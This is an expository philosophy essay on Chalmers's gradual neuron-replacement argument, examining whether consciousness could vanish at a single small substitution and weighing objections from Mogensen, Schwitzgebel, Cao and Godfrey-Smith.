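# Could consciousness vanish at a single replacement step? The argument from ever smaller substitutions

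## Gradual replacement of a brain, and the two ways consciousness could be lost

Gradual replacement is a thought experiment in which we imagine replacing the neurons of an ordinary conscious brain, a few at a time, with artificial parts that do the same work, until no neurons are left. Since about 1980, philosophers have used it to ask whether a mind depends on the brain's material or only on how the brain's parts interact. David Chalmers presented the best-known version in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) and described the replacement parts in more detail in *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

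Consciousness here means experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to see red or have a headache. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of the red or the throb of the headache, "qualia". Chalmers starts from the widely shared assumption that experience depends on the physical world through psychophysical laws, which specify which physical conditions go with which experiences. He asks what kind of physical condition these laws involve. Some writers have proposed the biochemistry of neurons and others quantum-mechanical properties. Chalmers proposes functional organization, the pattern of causal dependence among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of.

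### Functional organization and organizational invariance

Chalmers defines a functional organization only by the number of its components, the set of possible states for each component, and a system of dependency relations. These relations determine each component's next state from the current states of all the components and the current inputs. They also determine the system's outputs from its earlier states.

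A simple heating control, for example, has two components, a sensor that can be "cold" or "warm" and a relay that can be "on" or "off". The sensor's state depends on the temperature of the room, the relay goes on just after the sensor has been cold, and the heater runs while the relay is on. The organization is the same whether the sensor is a strip of bent metal or a digital chip.

A physical system realizes an organization when one can divide it into the right number of parts, with the right number of states, so that the causal relations among the parts match the specified dependencies. These relations must be reliable, so that one state follows another whenever the first occurs, not just on some occasion. This condition is very demanding for anything as complicated as a brain. Chalmers considers a system of a billion parts with ten states each. It has 10 to the power of a billion possible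 overall states, and for each of them the system must satisfy a conditional about what comes next. He uses the figure to counter the worry that a national economy or a pail of water might have the organization of a brain by accident.

A brain has many functional organizations, depending on how finely one divides it. At a very coarse level it has two components, the left and right hemispheres, but a much simpler device could have the same two-part organization without behaving at all like a person. Chalmers therefore considers only a level fine enough to determine the system's behavioural capacities. He thinks the level of individual neurons is probably fine enough, though he allows that a coarser level might suffice or a finer one might be necessary.

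Two systems are functional isomorphs when they share their organization at such a grain and are in corresponding states at the time in question. The second condition rules out cases like a sleeping twin, whose brain may have the same general organization as his waking brother's but who does not share his experiences. According to Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences qualitatively identical to that system's.

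Plenty of philosophers reject this. Some hold that only the right biochemistry can produce experience, in which case a silicon isomorph of a human being would have none. Their usual method is to describe an isomorph so strange that consciousness seems out of the question. Ned Block imagined the population of China taking over the roles of neurons, and John Searle imagined a system of water pipes. Chalmers grants that it is hard to believe such things could have experiences. But it is just as hard, he says, to see why a hundred billion neurons should have them, and yet a brain does. Neither side can get much further by comparing intuitions about finished systems, and this is why he turns to the systems in between. (Other opponents allow the isomorph experiences but say that they might differ from ours, with blue where we have red. Chalmers has a separate argument against that view.)

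### What kind of possibility is at stake

Chalmers thinks an unconscious isomorph can be described without contradiction, but he claims that the laws of our world do not permit one. He illustrates the difference with a plate released in a vacuum above the surface of a planet. There is no contradiction in the plate flying upward, but the laws of nature forbid it. Philosophers call what the laws permit naturally, empirically or nomologically possible, and the three terms are interchangeable in this debate.

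The distinction limits both sides. A coherent story about a silicon person with no inner life would not refute organizational invariance, just as a coherent story about a world without relativity would not refute Einstein. If Chalmers's argument succeeds, it would show that organization and experience go together by law, a position he calls nonreductive functionalism. It would not show that having a certain organization is all there is to being conscious. People can therefore accept nonreductive functionalism whether or not they think consciousness is something over and above the physical.

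### The replacement series

Chalmers argues by reductio ad absurdum. He assumes the view he wants to refute, then looks for a consequence too implausible to accept. The view is that a conscious person could have a functional isomorph with no experience at all. He supposes that this isomorph, which he calls Robot, has silicon chips where the person has neurons. Robot's internal processing follows the same causal pattern as the person's and produces the same behaviour.

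Chalmers constructs a series of intermediate cases between the person and Robot. In the first, a silicon chip replaces a single neuron and connects to exactly the same neurons as the original did. Since these neighbours still communicate by electrical and chemical signals, the chip needs transducers to convert the signals into digital form and effectors to convert its results back into electrical and chemical output. The chip might simulate the processes inside a neuron or look up the output in a stored table; either method works so long as each input leads to the right output.

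In the second case, a chip replaces a neighbouring neuron too. The first chip could convert its digital output into a chemical signal for the second to convert back, but Chalmers removes this step. The two chips can communicate directly, for instance by an electronic signal, provided that each still affects the other as the two neurons did. In later cases, chips replace more of the surrounding neurons. There is no biochemistry inside the silicon region, and transducers and effectors remain only at its border, where chips meet living neurons. In the last case, no neurons remain. If other cells, such as the glial cells that surround neurons, also turn out to play a part in the processing, chips replace them as well.

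Throughout the series, the system has a body, receives sensory input and moves its limbs. Every case is a functional isomorph of the original person, and only the material varies.

Chalmers describes a series of separate systems, each with slightly more silicon than the last. Speaks (2018), in the teaching handout *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, instead describes a single patient who has a long run of operations. The choice makes no important difference at this stage, but in Chalmers's version "fading" describes a difference between neighbouring systems and need not be an event that anyone lives through.

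Nobody can carry out these operations, but Chalmers does not think this matters, because he is asking what the intermediate systems would experience if they existed. A more serious worry is that the laws of nature might prevent silicon from doing what a neuron does. There would then be no silicon isomorphs, and organizational invariance, which concerns only isomorphs, would not apply to silicon. It would still apply to any other material that could do what a neuron does, and silicon is only an example. Chalmers extends the series from Robot to Block's population by enlarging the silicon system until it covers many square miles, slowing it down, and replacing the chips with people one at a time.

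### Fading or sudden loss

Chalmers imagines the original person at a basketball game, with a throbbing headache, surrounded by bright red and yellow uniforms, shouting fans and the smell of junk food. Robot, in the same seat, processes the same input and cheers at the same moments, but experiences nothing. Chalmers asks what the systems in between experience.

The earliest cases presumably have experiences much like the person's, and the latest have little or none. Chalmers describes two ways experience could be lost along the series. It may fade, growing weaker or poorer over many cases before it ends, which he calls "fading qualia". Or it may vanish suddenly, with rich experience in one case and none in the next, which he calls "suddenly disappearing qualia".

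Chalmers counts it as sudden loss if the colours keep all their distinctions, with every shade of red still different from every other, until they all vanish together at one step. A mixed course is also conceivable, in which experience thins out over the first third of the series and the rest then stops at a single step. That series would contain faded cases, so any argument against fading would also count against it. An experience that had already dwindled to almost nothing might also end at a definite step, but this would not be sudden loss in Chalmers's sense, because the experience just before the end would not be rich.

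To argue against fading, Chalmers describes Joe, a system about halfway along the series. Joe sees tepid pink where the original person sees bright red, and many shades that differ for that person look alike to him. He experiences the roar of a crowd as a distant rumble and a headache as a slight twinge. But Joe is a functional isomorph of the original person, so he still exclaims over the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. If judgments are functional states, as Chalmers thinks plausible, Joe also sincerely judges that his experiences are this vivid. He would then be conscious, rational and unimpaired, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. In familiar cases of fading, such as falling asleep, functioning declines along with experience. People who deny their own blindness make large mistakes about their experience, but unlike Joe, they have a damaged capacity to form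 beliefs. Chalmers concludes that a being like Joe is logically possible but very unlikely to exist in nature, because unimpaired conscious beings generally judge their own experiences correctly. This has only been checked in beings with brains made of neurons, so an opponent may doubt that it applies to Joe, but it is the only evidence available and it favours Chalmers.

Even if Joe's experience has not faded, Robot might not be conscious. Experience might stay fully vivid in Joe and in many cases after him, and then vanish at one step. Chalmers's argument therefore has to rule out both fading and sudden loss, which is easy to miss when the argument is stated briefly. Speaks, for example, reconstructs it with two premises: if absent qualia are possible then fading qualia are possible, and fading qualia are not possible. Neither premise mentions sudden loss, but the first is true only if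 sudden loss cannot happen. Speaks then gives Chalmers's reason for ruling it out, which is that sudden loss would make the psychophysical laws oddly discontinuous.

### Earlier versions, and how much Chalmers claims

Before Chalmers, Pylyshyn (1980), in *The 'causal power' of machines*, imagined chips replacing brain cells one by one to challenge Searle, who held that a system with the right functional organization might still lack the brain's power to produce a mind. Pylyshyn said that, on Searle's view, the patient would go on talking as before but at some point stop meaning anything by it. This version is about meaning and hardly touches on experience. Steven Savitt (1982) and Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, developed arguments closer to Chalmers's, also in reply to Searle. Cuda went further than Chalmers in thinking it senseless to describe a system as mistaken in the way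 Joe would be, whereas Chalmers finds the description coherent but doubts that anything fits it.

In one version of the case in Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the patient knows he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Unlike Joe, he is not mistaken about his fading experience. Chalmers answers that nothing in the system's processing could correspond to the patient's horror, his new belief or his wish to scream, because the remaining neurons do just what they did before and the chips do what the missing neurons did.

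Chalmers calls this a plausibility argument, not a proof. He does not expect proofs about consciousness, since we cannot even disprove the hypothesis that only one being is conscious. He claims that denying organizational invariance is harder to defend than people had supposed. Anyone who believes that Robot is unconscious has to accept either that there could be beings like Joe or that a single small replacement could end rich experience. Chalmers spends several pages on Joe, but only one paragraph and a note on sudden loss.

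## The three objections to sudden loss

Chalmers's case against sudden loss relies on assumptions he makes elsewhere in his 1995 paper. Combined with his case against fading, the whole argument runs like this:

1. The person at the start of the series has rich experience.
2. Robot, at the end, has none. (This is the assumption Chalmers wants to refute.)
3. The series has finitely many cases, and each differs from the last by one small replacement.
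4. Every case is either conscious or not conscious.
5. So there is a critical step, a replacement with a conscious case just before it and an unconscious case just after it.
6. The case just before the critical step has either rich experience or faded experience.
7. No case has faded experience, because such a system would be like Joe.
8. So the critical step takes a system from rich experience to none.
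9. No single small replacement can do that.

Steps 8 and 9 contradict each other, so Chalmers rejects step 2 and concludes that Robot is conscious. People who still think Robot is unconscious usually reject step 4, 7 or 9. Those who reject step 4 think some mixtures of neurons and chips would be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. The three objections to sudden loss are reasons to believe step 9.

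### Why there must be a critical step

Step 5 follows from the earlier steps. The cases can be numbered so that case 0 is the intact brain, case 1 has one artificial neuron, and so on up to case N, which is Robot. Robot is not conscious, so at least one case is unconscious. Let k be the number of the first unconscious case. The intact person is conscious, so k is not 0 and there is a case k − 1. That case must be conscious, because k is the first case that isn't. The replacement that turns case k − 1 into case k is therefore a critical step.

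The proof works only if the series advances in separate steps. Suppose instead that a dial turned smoothly from "all neurons" to "all silicon", and that every setting before halfway was conscious and every setting from halfway onwards was not. Halfway would be the first unconscious setting, but there would be no last conscious one, because there is always another setting between any earlier one and halfway. This cannot happen in Chalmers's series, because neurons come in whole numbers.

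The proof does not depend on facts about brains. It works equally well for a row of lamps in which the first is lit and the last is dark. It does not establish where the critical step is, or that there is only one. Consciousness might disappear at one replacement, return at another and disappear again later, but if it never returns once lost, there is exactly one critical step.

We also can't rule out a critical step by checking a few replacements. In Cuda's version, homunculi, or tiny people, replace the neurons of a man called Fred one by one. Cuda compares the systems in pairs and takes the first pair to be mentally equivalent, which most opponents could accept. But this kind of argument must also cover every later pair, because a single exception is enough for consciousness to be lost.

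### A boundary and a large drop

Experience that fades also ends at a critical step. If it grows steadily weaker and finally stops, there is a last case with very faint experience, followed by a case with none.

Imagine that we could score the richness of experience from 10, for the person at the basketball game, down to 0, for no experience at all. Imagine too that ten replacements are enough to turn the person into Robot. That gives eleven cases, and experience might be lost in either of these ways:

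| Replacements made | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sudden loss | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The tenth replacement is the critical step in both series, though the sudden loss could equally have come at the third or the seventh. In the fading series this replacement removes one point of richness, like each of the others, while in the sudden-loss series it removes all ten.

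More generally, if the original experience has richness R and there are N replacements, the drops must add up to R. At least one drop must be as large as R/N, but none has to be larger. For a brain with a hundred billion neurons, an even fade would remove a hundred-billionth of the original richness at each step, including the last. The proof that there is a critical step therefore gives us no reason to expect a large drop. Chalmers needs a separate argument that a large drop is impossible, and that argument has to allow small drops, or it would rule out fading without any appeal to the case of Joe.

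This is also why Chalmers denies that he is giving a sorites argument. A sorites argument "proves" that one grain of sand is a heap by assuming that taking a single grain from a heap always leaves a heap. The matching premise about consciousness is the tolerance principle, that one small substitution can never turn a conscious system into one that is not conscious. If we accepted it, we could infer directly that Robot is conscious because the original person is. But Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that Chalmers does not assume this principle. Chalmers seems to allow, at least for the sake of argument, that a single replacement might take a system from badly degraded experience to none.

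Chalmers assumes a weaker premise, that one small substitution never takes a system from rich experience to no experience. Repeating this premise does not show that Robot is conscious. If one case has rich experience, the next must have some experience, but it may be slightly less rich. After enough steps, the experience may be too poor for the premise to apply.

Someone might object that the difference between some experience and none is enormous however faint the experience is, so a drop in score from 1 to 0 is as hard to believe as a drop from 10 to 0. Chalmers shows some sympathy for this in a passage from *The Conscious Mind* that Mogensen quotes, where he finds it odd that a system with n elements could not be conscious while a system with n + 1 elements could be. But a lamp on a dimmer also passes from lit to unlit at some point, and nobody finds this strange, because by then its brightness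 has fallen almost to nothing. If experience comes in degrees as brightness does, it can end without a large change in anything. If it does not come in degrees, it cannot fade, and Chalmers's opponent is left with sudden loss or with cases that are neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious.

If we use a single score, we also assume that experience can diminish in only one way. Mogensen discusses Nick Bostrom's (2006) suggestion that Joe's experience has the same quality as the original person's but that there is less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. Mogensen says this is sudden loss if the quality stays the same until the final step, which fits Chalmers's usage. But the quantity of experience, as Bostrom measures it, might decline smoothly over the same series, so whether a drop counts as large can depend on what we measure.

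### Switching experience on and off

Chalmers gives three reasons for thinking that no single replacement could end rich experience. If one could, we could make "a field of experience" come and go by swapping the neuron and its chip back and forth. Any point of loss, such as when 50 or 25 per cent of the neurons remain, would be arbitrary. And the laws of nature would contain a brute discontinuity, a jump that a basic law produces directly, with no intermediate values. This last objection depends on what the laws of physics are like, but we can assess the other two without settling that. According to Mogensen, the switching objection appears in the 1995 paper but not in the 1996 book, where Chalmers relies on arbitrariness and discontinuity.

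The two systems on either side of the critical step differ in only one part, which is a neuron in the first and a chip in the second. We could fit both parts into one head and use a switch to choose which of them affects the rest of the brain. If experience depends on the parts in use at the time, flipping the switch turns one system into the other. The person at the basketball game would stop experiencing the uniforms, the noise and the headache all at once, start again at the next flip, and cheer in the right places throughout.

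Chalmers finds this implausible, "if not entirely bizarre", but he does not say exactly what is wrong with it. One worry might be that nobody would notice. The system's functional organization stays the same whichever way the switch is set, so the person would never pause or remark on anything. Chalmers accepts this consequence in a related thought experiment, where the switch controls a larger silicon circuit and the question is whether red would turn to blue. He says there would be no point in running that experiment, since we already know the subject would report no change. The same is true of the single neuron, so no report could show whether the experience goes on and off or stays on.

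Mogensen replies that unnoticed interruptions may be ordinary. He takes seriously the hypothesis that normal experience consists of discrete frames with gaps between them, citing VanRullen (2016) and Herzog and colleagues (2020) as evidence. If such gaps exist, we should expect not to notice them, because nobody is there to notice a gap while it lasts.

Evidence that experience comes in frames would not automatically be evidence of gaps between them, since each frame might last until the next one arrives. Only frames with gaps would resemble flipping the switch. Still, Mogensen's reply does not require the hypothesis to be true. If it is a reasonable scientific hypothesis that our own experience stops and starts without our noticing, then we cannot dismiss sudden loss just because it would allow the same thing.

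Gaps between frames would presumably be very short, though, whereas an experimenter could leave the chip switched in for an hour. When the neuron took over again, the person would seem to remember watching an hour of basketball that she had never experienced. Her mistake is serious, but it is about the past, and during the missing hour she had no experience to be wrong about. Joe, by contrast, is wrong about the experience he is having now. Mogensen draws a similar contrast with the case in which red turns to blue, where the person is conscious the whole time and still fails to notice the change.

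Anyone who believes that Robot is unconscious already has to accept false memories of this kind. Suppose that after the game we replaced all of Robot's chips with living neurons in the corresponding states. The resulting person would remember the whole game, although Robot had experienced none of it. These false memories result from Robot's lack of experience, so they would occur whether experience faded along the series or vanished at one step.

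Apart from the worries about noticing and remembering, the remaining objection is surprise that one neuron could make so much difference. That surprise may be reasonable, but it is only a reaction to step 9 being false. The switch makes sudden loss easier to picture but does little to show that it cannot happen.

### An arbitrary point of loss

One objection is that any point in the series at which experience suddenly ended would be arbitrary. Why should a brain be conscious with 50 per cent of its original neurons left but unconscious with one fewer? Why shouldn't the threshold be 25 per cent, or 61?

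One reply is that physics also contains numbers that look arbitrary. The fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic interaction, is about 1/137, and no accepted theory explains why it has that value. Physicists would like an explanation, but they accept electromagnetism without one. If a psychophysical law is basic, as Chalmers thinks such laws may be, we should not be surprised if it contains a number that nothing further explains.

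The comparison with physical constants is limited. We accept unexplained constants because we cannot do without them. The fine-structure constant appears in many different phenomena, and physicists can measure it in several independent ways and check that the answers agree. No observation could support a threshold for consciousness at 50 per cent replacement over one at 25, because every system in the series behaves the same way and gives the same reports. Organizational invariance, a rival law, needs no such threshold. Other things being equal, it is reasonable to prefer a law without an extra number that nobody could ever measure.

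So arbitrariness does count against sudden loss, but only in comparison with other views, and only if other things are equal. An opponent with independent grounds for thinking that neural tissue matters could accept that there is a threshold and admit not knowing where it is. Organizational invariance does not remove every threshold either. If we removed neurons without replacing them, consciousness would eventually end, and a complete theory would have to tell us which organizations are sufficient for it. Chalmers can say that in this case experience declines along with functioning, so the final drop is small and an unexplained threshold is easier to accept.

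Percentages also leave out the order in which we replace the neurons. Mogensen asks what would happen if we began with all and only the neurons that encode visual information. It is natural to think that vision would go first, leaving the sound of the crowd and the headache. We would then have a conscious system, much like Joe, that sincerely claims to see bright uniforms but sees nothing. To avoid this, a defender of sudden loss has to hold that all experience disappears at once, whatever order we choose.

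Mogensen describes a view, which he calls neural holism, on which consciousness would vanish all at once. On this view, the brain activity that encodes sights or sounds produces experience only as part of an overarching pattern that binds together activity across the brain. Replacing the visual neurons would therefore not leave a person with hearing but no sight. The person would either remain fully conscious, sight included, or have no experience at all. Holism is controversial, but sudden loss needs something like it, because otherwise some orders of replacement would cause partial loss, which is open to the same objection as fading.

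Mogensen also answers the charge of arbitrariness more directly. He imagines writing the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in pencil over and over, pressing less each time, until there is no sentence on the page. As long as there is a sentence there at all, it describes the socks as bright yellow, however faint the writing. The content stays the same until it is lost, even though the pencil marks that carry it fade gradually.

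Experience might work the same way. The brain activity that carries the experience of a bright yellow jersey could become less and less clearly brain activity, while the jersey looked just as bright, until the activity no longer carried any experience. Mogensen concludes that the end of vivid experience at one small step need not be arbitrary or mysterious, because contents are often related to their carriers in this way.

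The example shows that content can vanish without fading first. It also suggests how the stopping point might be explained. The description of the socks disappears when the marks no longer form a sentence, and we do not need a separate law with an unexplained number to tell us this. But pressing less hard makes writing harder to read, whereas a chip does its neuron's work just as well as the neuron did, so no signal in the brain gets weaker. The comparison therefore works only if being made of neurons matters to experience in something like the way that legibility matters to a sentence. People who already hold a biological theory of consciousness will accept this assumption, and for them the pencil case makes the stopping point seem much less arbitrary. Chalmers's argument is aimed at that theory, so he has no reason to grant this assumption.

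### What a single neuron can do

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, criticizes the other half of the argument. He thinks that people who doubt Robot's reports about its experience have no good reason to trust the reports of systems like Joe. But he agrees with Chalmers about sudden loss and gives two reasons of his own.

One objection is that, before we look at any evidence, it would be odd for an arbitrarily tiny change in the brain to end all experience. This is close to what Chalmers says about switching, and has about the same force. It relies on the expectation that large effects need large causes, which is often reasonable but has plenty of exceptions.

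Schwitzgebel's other reason is empirical. As far as we understand the brain, differences of one neuron or less rarely have dramatic effects unless they cascade into larger differences. He takes consciousness to be a property of large assemblies of neurons, and one that tiny changes do not disturb. This is better evidence than anything in Chalmers's paragraph because it rests on what we know about brains rather than on how strange the case seems.

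However, it bears most directly on the beginning of the series. The brains we have studied are made entirely of living cells, and they can lose a neuron without losing consciousness. We have never studied a brain that is half silicon. A rope with a hundred strands will hold if we cut one, but this does not show that it will hold if we cut another after ninety are gone. An opponent can say that consciousness is similarly robust while most neurons are in place, and that the critical step comes much later.

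The rope comparison helps the opponent less than it seems to. Cutting one more strand can break a rope because, once most of the strands are gone, each remaining one carries a much greater load. The remaining neurons in the replacement series take on no extra load. They receive the same signals as before and respond in the same way, however many of their neighbours are chips. Schwitzgebel's exception for cascades does not apply either, since a chip sends exactly the signals its neuron would have sent. If replacing one more neuron ends a whole field of experience, this must be because of what the neuron is made of, since the replacement does not change what the rest of the brain does.

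## Dividing each replacement into smaller steps

A neuron contains many molecules, so we could make much smaller changes to a brain than replacing a whole neuron. Chalmers uses this fact to make sudden loss look even less likely. He says in the 1995 paper that if replacing one neuron could end experience, we might repeat the experiment within that neuron and eventually find that replacing "a few molecules" eliminates experience. He repeats the remark in the 1996 book and adds in parentheses that otherwise we return to the case of fading experience.

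Anyone who thinks experience could end when a single neuron is replaced therefore has to say what would happen if we replaced that neuron bit by bit. Perhaps replacing just a few molecules would cause the whole loss. Otherwise experience would decline as we replaced a larger number of molecules, and some of the intermediate systems would have weakened experience.

### Finding the critical part

Suppose the 501st neuron is the critical one, so that the system has rich experience with 500 neurons replaced and none with 501. We divide that neuron into a thousand parts and replace them one at a time, leaving the rest of the brain unchanged. This series also starts with a conscious system and ends with an unconscious one, so by the same proof, one of the thousand parts must be critical.

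We can then divide the critical part into a thousand smaller parts and do the same with those. If a neuron had a million molecules, two rounds would take us from the neuron to a single molecule. Real neurons have far more molecules, but each round makes the part a thousand times smaller, so we would need only a few extra rounds.

So however small we make the pieces, there will be a critical one. This conclusion depends on the earlier assumption that every case is either conscious or not, and also on the assumption that systems with a partly replaced neuron could exist.

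The proof does not rule out a critical step at any of these scales. Suppose we fill a tank to a painted line, one bucket at a time. One of the buckets will bring the water to the line. If we pour that bucket in by the cup, one of the cups will do it, and if we use a dropper, one of the drops will. Pouring in smaller amounts does not show that the water cannot reach the line.

Even if replacing the 501st neuron takes the system from rich experience to none, replacing a single molecule in it need not do the same. Replacing the critical molecule might remove only the last trace of experience, after earlier molecular replacements have removed the rest.

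Division also helps Chalmers because his case against sudden loss gets stronger as the steps get smaller. He says so when answering the objection that a similar argument would show that even Block's giant look-up table is conscious, since we could construct a series from a person to anything that behaves like one. (The table is an imaginary device that stores an output for every pattern of inputs.) Part of his reply is that there is no obvious way to get from a person to the table by small steps while keeping the behaviour the same, and that if the steps were large, sudden loss would no longer be so implausible. By the same standard, it should be harder to believe that replacing one molecule could end all experience than that replacing one neuron could. But this only counts against an opponent who has to put the whole loss into one step however small the steps become. Whether she has to do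 so depends on how experience varies with the number of molecules replaced.

### A steep decline and a jump

An invented example, which is not in Chalmers, shows the difference. Imagine a tiny brain of 1,000 neurons with a million molecules each, or a billion molecules altogether. Let x be the fraction of the molecules that we have replaced, and let C(x) be the richness of the system's experience, from 1 for the original person down to 0 for no experience. Suppose that richness depends only on x, in this way:

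C(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(10,000(x − 0.5005)))

Here exp(y) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power y. When x is well below 0.5005, the exponential is close to 0, so C is close to 1. When x is well above 0.5005, the exponential is very large, so C is close to 0. The number 10,000 determines how steeply C falls around x = 0.5005.

If we replace whole neurons, x is 0.5 after the 500th replacement and C is about 0.993. After the 501st, x is 0.501 and C is about 0.007, so that one replacement removes about 0.99 of the original experience. The replacements just before and after it remove less than 0.01 each, and the other 997 together remove less than a millionth. If we looked only at whole neurons, this would look very much like sudden loss.

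Now we replace the 501st neuron one molecule at a time. Replacing each of its million molecules changes x by a billionth. The curve is steepest at x = 0.5005, where its slope is 10,000/4, or 2,500, so each replacement can remove at most 2,500 billionths, or 0.0000025, of the original experience. The large loss at the 501st neuron is the sum of these small losses.

Suppose instead that C is 1 when x is below 0.5005 and 0 otherwise. Replacing the 501st neuron again ends the experience. But if we replace that neuron one molecule at a time, the first 499,999 replacements make no difference, the 500,000th reduces C from 1 to 0, and the remaining half million change nothing. The table gives the largest loss at any one step for each step size.

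| Amount replaced at each step | Largest loss with the steep curve | Largest loss with the jump |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 0.99 | 1 |
| 100,000 molecules | 0.23 | 1 |
| 10,000 molecules | 0.025 | 1 |
| 1,000 molecules | 0.0025 | 1 |
| One molecule | 0.0000025 | 1 |

The curve shows steep dependence, in which one quantity changes a lot over a small change in another but passes through every value in between. If we replace whole neurons, we can hardly tell this from a jump, but with smaller pieces the difference is obvious.

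To find out whether there is a jump, we have to follow the largest loss from one round of division to the next, which may be in a different neuron from the one where consciousness ends. The formula never quite reaches 0, so suppose we count anything below a millionth as no experience. On the steep curve, consciousness then ends most of the way through the 502nd neuron, not in the 501st. If we looked for the last conscious case, we would find a molecule whose replacement removes only about a millionth of the original experience.

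Division also has a limit, because matter comes in separate pieces. If we changed the 10,000 in the formula to 10,000,000,000, the curve would still be smooth, but replacing two neighbouring molecules would remove nearly all the experience, about half each. To find most of the values in between, we would have to replace a fraction of a molecule. We might get a little further by replacing its atoms one by one, but atoms come in whole numbers too. So if the losses become tiny at some scale, we know the decline is gradual, but if a large loss remains at the smallest scale we can reach, it might be a jump or an even steeper curve.

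We could continue by sliding the last molecule gradually out of place, since its position can vary smoothly. But then no case would have a next one, as with the dial that turns from "all neurons" to "all silicon", so the proof that there is a last conscious case would no longer apply.

### Weakened experience inside one neuron

On the steep curve, a system with half of its 501st neuron replaced has half the original richness of experience. About 440,000 consecutive cases have a richness between 0.9 and 0.1. If they are functional isomorphs of the original person, Chalmers can object to many of them as he objects to Joe. A steep decline is therefore fading over a short stretch of the series, rather than an alternative to both fading and sudden loss.

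The objection may not be as strong as before, however. The 440,000 cases make up only 0.044 per cent of the series. Nearly all the systems before them have close to full experience and describe it correctly, while nearly all those after them have almost none. Chalmers grants that in a system with no experience at all, "there is nobody in there to be wrong". A steep decline therefore leaves very few systems that are conscious and also badly mistaken about their experience, and there might never be any if surgeons always replaced whole neurons.

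The question is what such systems would experience if they existed, so it doesn't help the opponent much that there might never be any. We could replace half of the 501st neuron and leave it like that for a year. The person would go to work, complain about her headaches and admire the sunset, all with half the experience she thought she had. Her condition would be just as strange even if few others shared it.

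The small number of cases matters more given Chalmers's evidence. The familiar cases in which people judge their own experience correctly support a general regularity. They also fit Chalmers's stronger claim, that no rational system with unimpaired cognitive mechanisms can be massively mistaken about its experience, but they don't establish it. If a law of nature ties judgment to experience in this way, a single exception refutes the opponent. But if there is only a reliable regularity, a theory with exceptions in a small part of an unusual series departs from it less than a theory with exceptions across half the series.

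An opponent who accepts fading therefore does somewhat better if she makes it steep, but her view also becomes more arbitrary. An even fade, in which C is simply 1 − x, requires no special numbers. The steep curve requires one number for where the decline comes and another for how steep it is, and nothing explains either. The steepness number also becomes more extreme as the brain gets bigger. To fit the same decline into one neuron out of a hundred billion, we would have to replace the 10,000 in the formula with a trillion.

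### Replacing part of a neuron

All this assumes that a brain with one neuron partly replaced could still work and remain a functional isomorph of the original. If it were not an isomorph, its judgments might change along with its experience, unlike Joe's.

Chalmers thinks isomorphs probably have to match only at the level of whole neurons, and Mogensen adds that even coarser replacements might preserve behaviour. A match at the neuron level depends on which signals a neuron sends, given its state and the signals it receives. A mixture of neuron and chip can therefore count as the same component if it sends the right signals, whatever happens inside it.

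Some ways of dividing the replacement will not produce such a mixture. If we took the neuron apart molecule by molecule and assembled a chip in its place, halfway through we would have a leaking cell and an unfinished circuit, and the neighbouring neurons would get the wrong signals. Any decline in the person's experience would then be no more puzzling than falling asleep.

A better method would be to build the whole chip beside the neuron first, then hand over the neuron's connections. A neuron affects others mainly at synapses, junctions where it usually releases a chemical that the next cell detects. The chip could take over these synapses one at a time, while the neighbouring cells kept receiving the same signals. Since a neuron can have thousands of synapses, the replacement could be divided into thousands of steps.

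Some biological facts make this kind of division look natural. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, points out that the relevant working unit may sometimes be smaller than a neuron, such as a single dendrite (one of the branches through which a neuron receives signals) or a small group of dendrites. Electrical spikes in dendrites can cause chemicals to be released nearby while rarely affecting the cell body. A chip might take over one dendrite before the others.

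We could even continue the handover inside a single synapse. Chalmers imagines that a chip's effectors hold a small store of the chemicals they release. We could let this store supply one molecule of each release, then two, while the neuron supplied the rest. Each step would change only the source of one molecule per release, since the new molecule would be of the same kind as the old one. The opponent would have to say that experience depends on how much of the neuron's work the neuron itself still does.

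Chalmers's remark suggests something more literal, with artificial parts replacing the neuron's own molecules. The functional equivalent of one molecule is hard to define. An ion channel, for example, is a protein in the cell's outer membrane that lets charged atoms through, and their flow controls whether a signal travels along the neuron. If the channel's function is only to open at the right moment and let the right atoms pass, a rather different molecule might work. But the cell also builds the protein, moves it into position, attaches other molecules to it and eventually breaks it down. A substitute that took part in all of this would need almost the same shape and pattern of electric charge, so it would be almost the same molecule.

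The more of a molecule's activity we include in its function, then, the less its replacement can differ from the original. A series that preserved everything each molecule does might end with a brain very like a living one, which even a biological theorist would expect to be conscious. It would not lead to Robot, because to get there we have to preserve only what each neuron does as a whole and let the functions of its individual molecules change.

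### How much biological detail matters

Some philosophers doubt that artificial parts could preserve even what a whole neuron does. Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, describes how the inside of a cell differs from the inside of an ordinary machine. The chemistry that keeps a cell alive happens in water at the scale of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), where water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second. The forces on the cell's working parts are much stronger than the forces those parts can exert, so the parts work by nudging random movements in useful directions.

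Godfrey-Smith thinks silicon parts would do different things from neurons. He isn't claiming that they could do everything neurons do and still fail to produce experience. Two systems that look alike in a rough description can differ in a more detailed one, so functional similarity is always a matter of degree. He argues that as we replaced more neurons, the system would work increasingly differently inside, and its behavior would have to become increasingly different too.

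In a later talk, *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) gives some simple examples. One process might take a millisecond longer in the artificial system, or there might be a few more ions in one place, just as a person might lift her arm a millimetre higher than last time. He concludes that it makes no sense to talk of a perfect functional duplicate of a brain. Since small differences would accumulate as the replacements went on, we have no reason to think that experience would stay the same.

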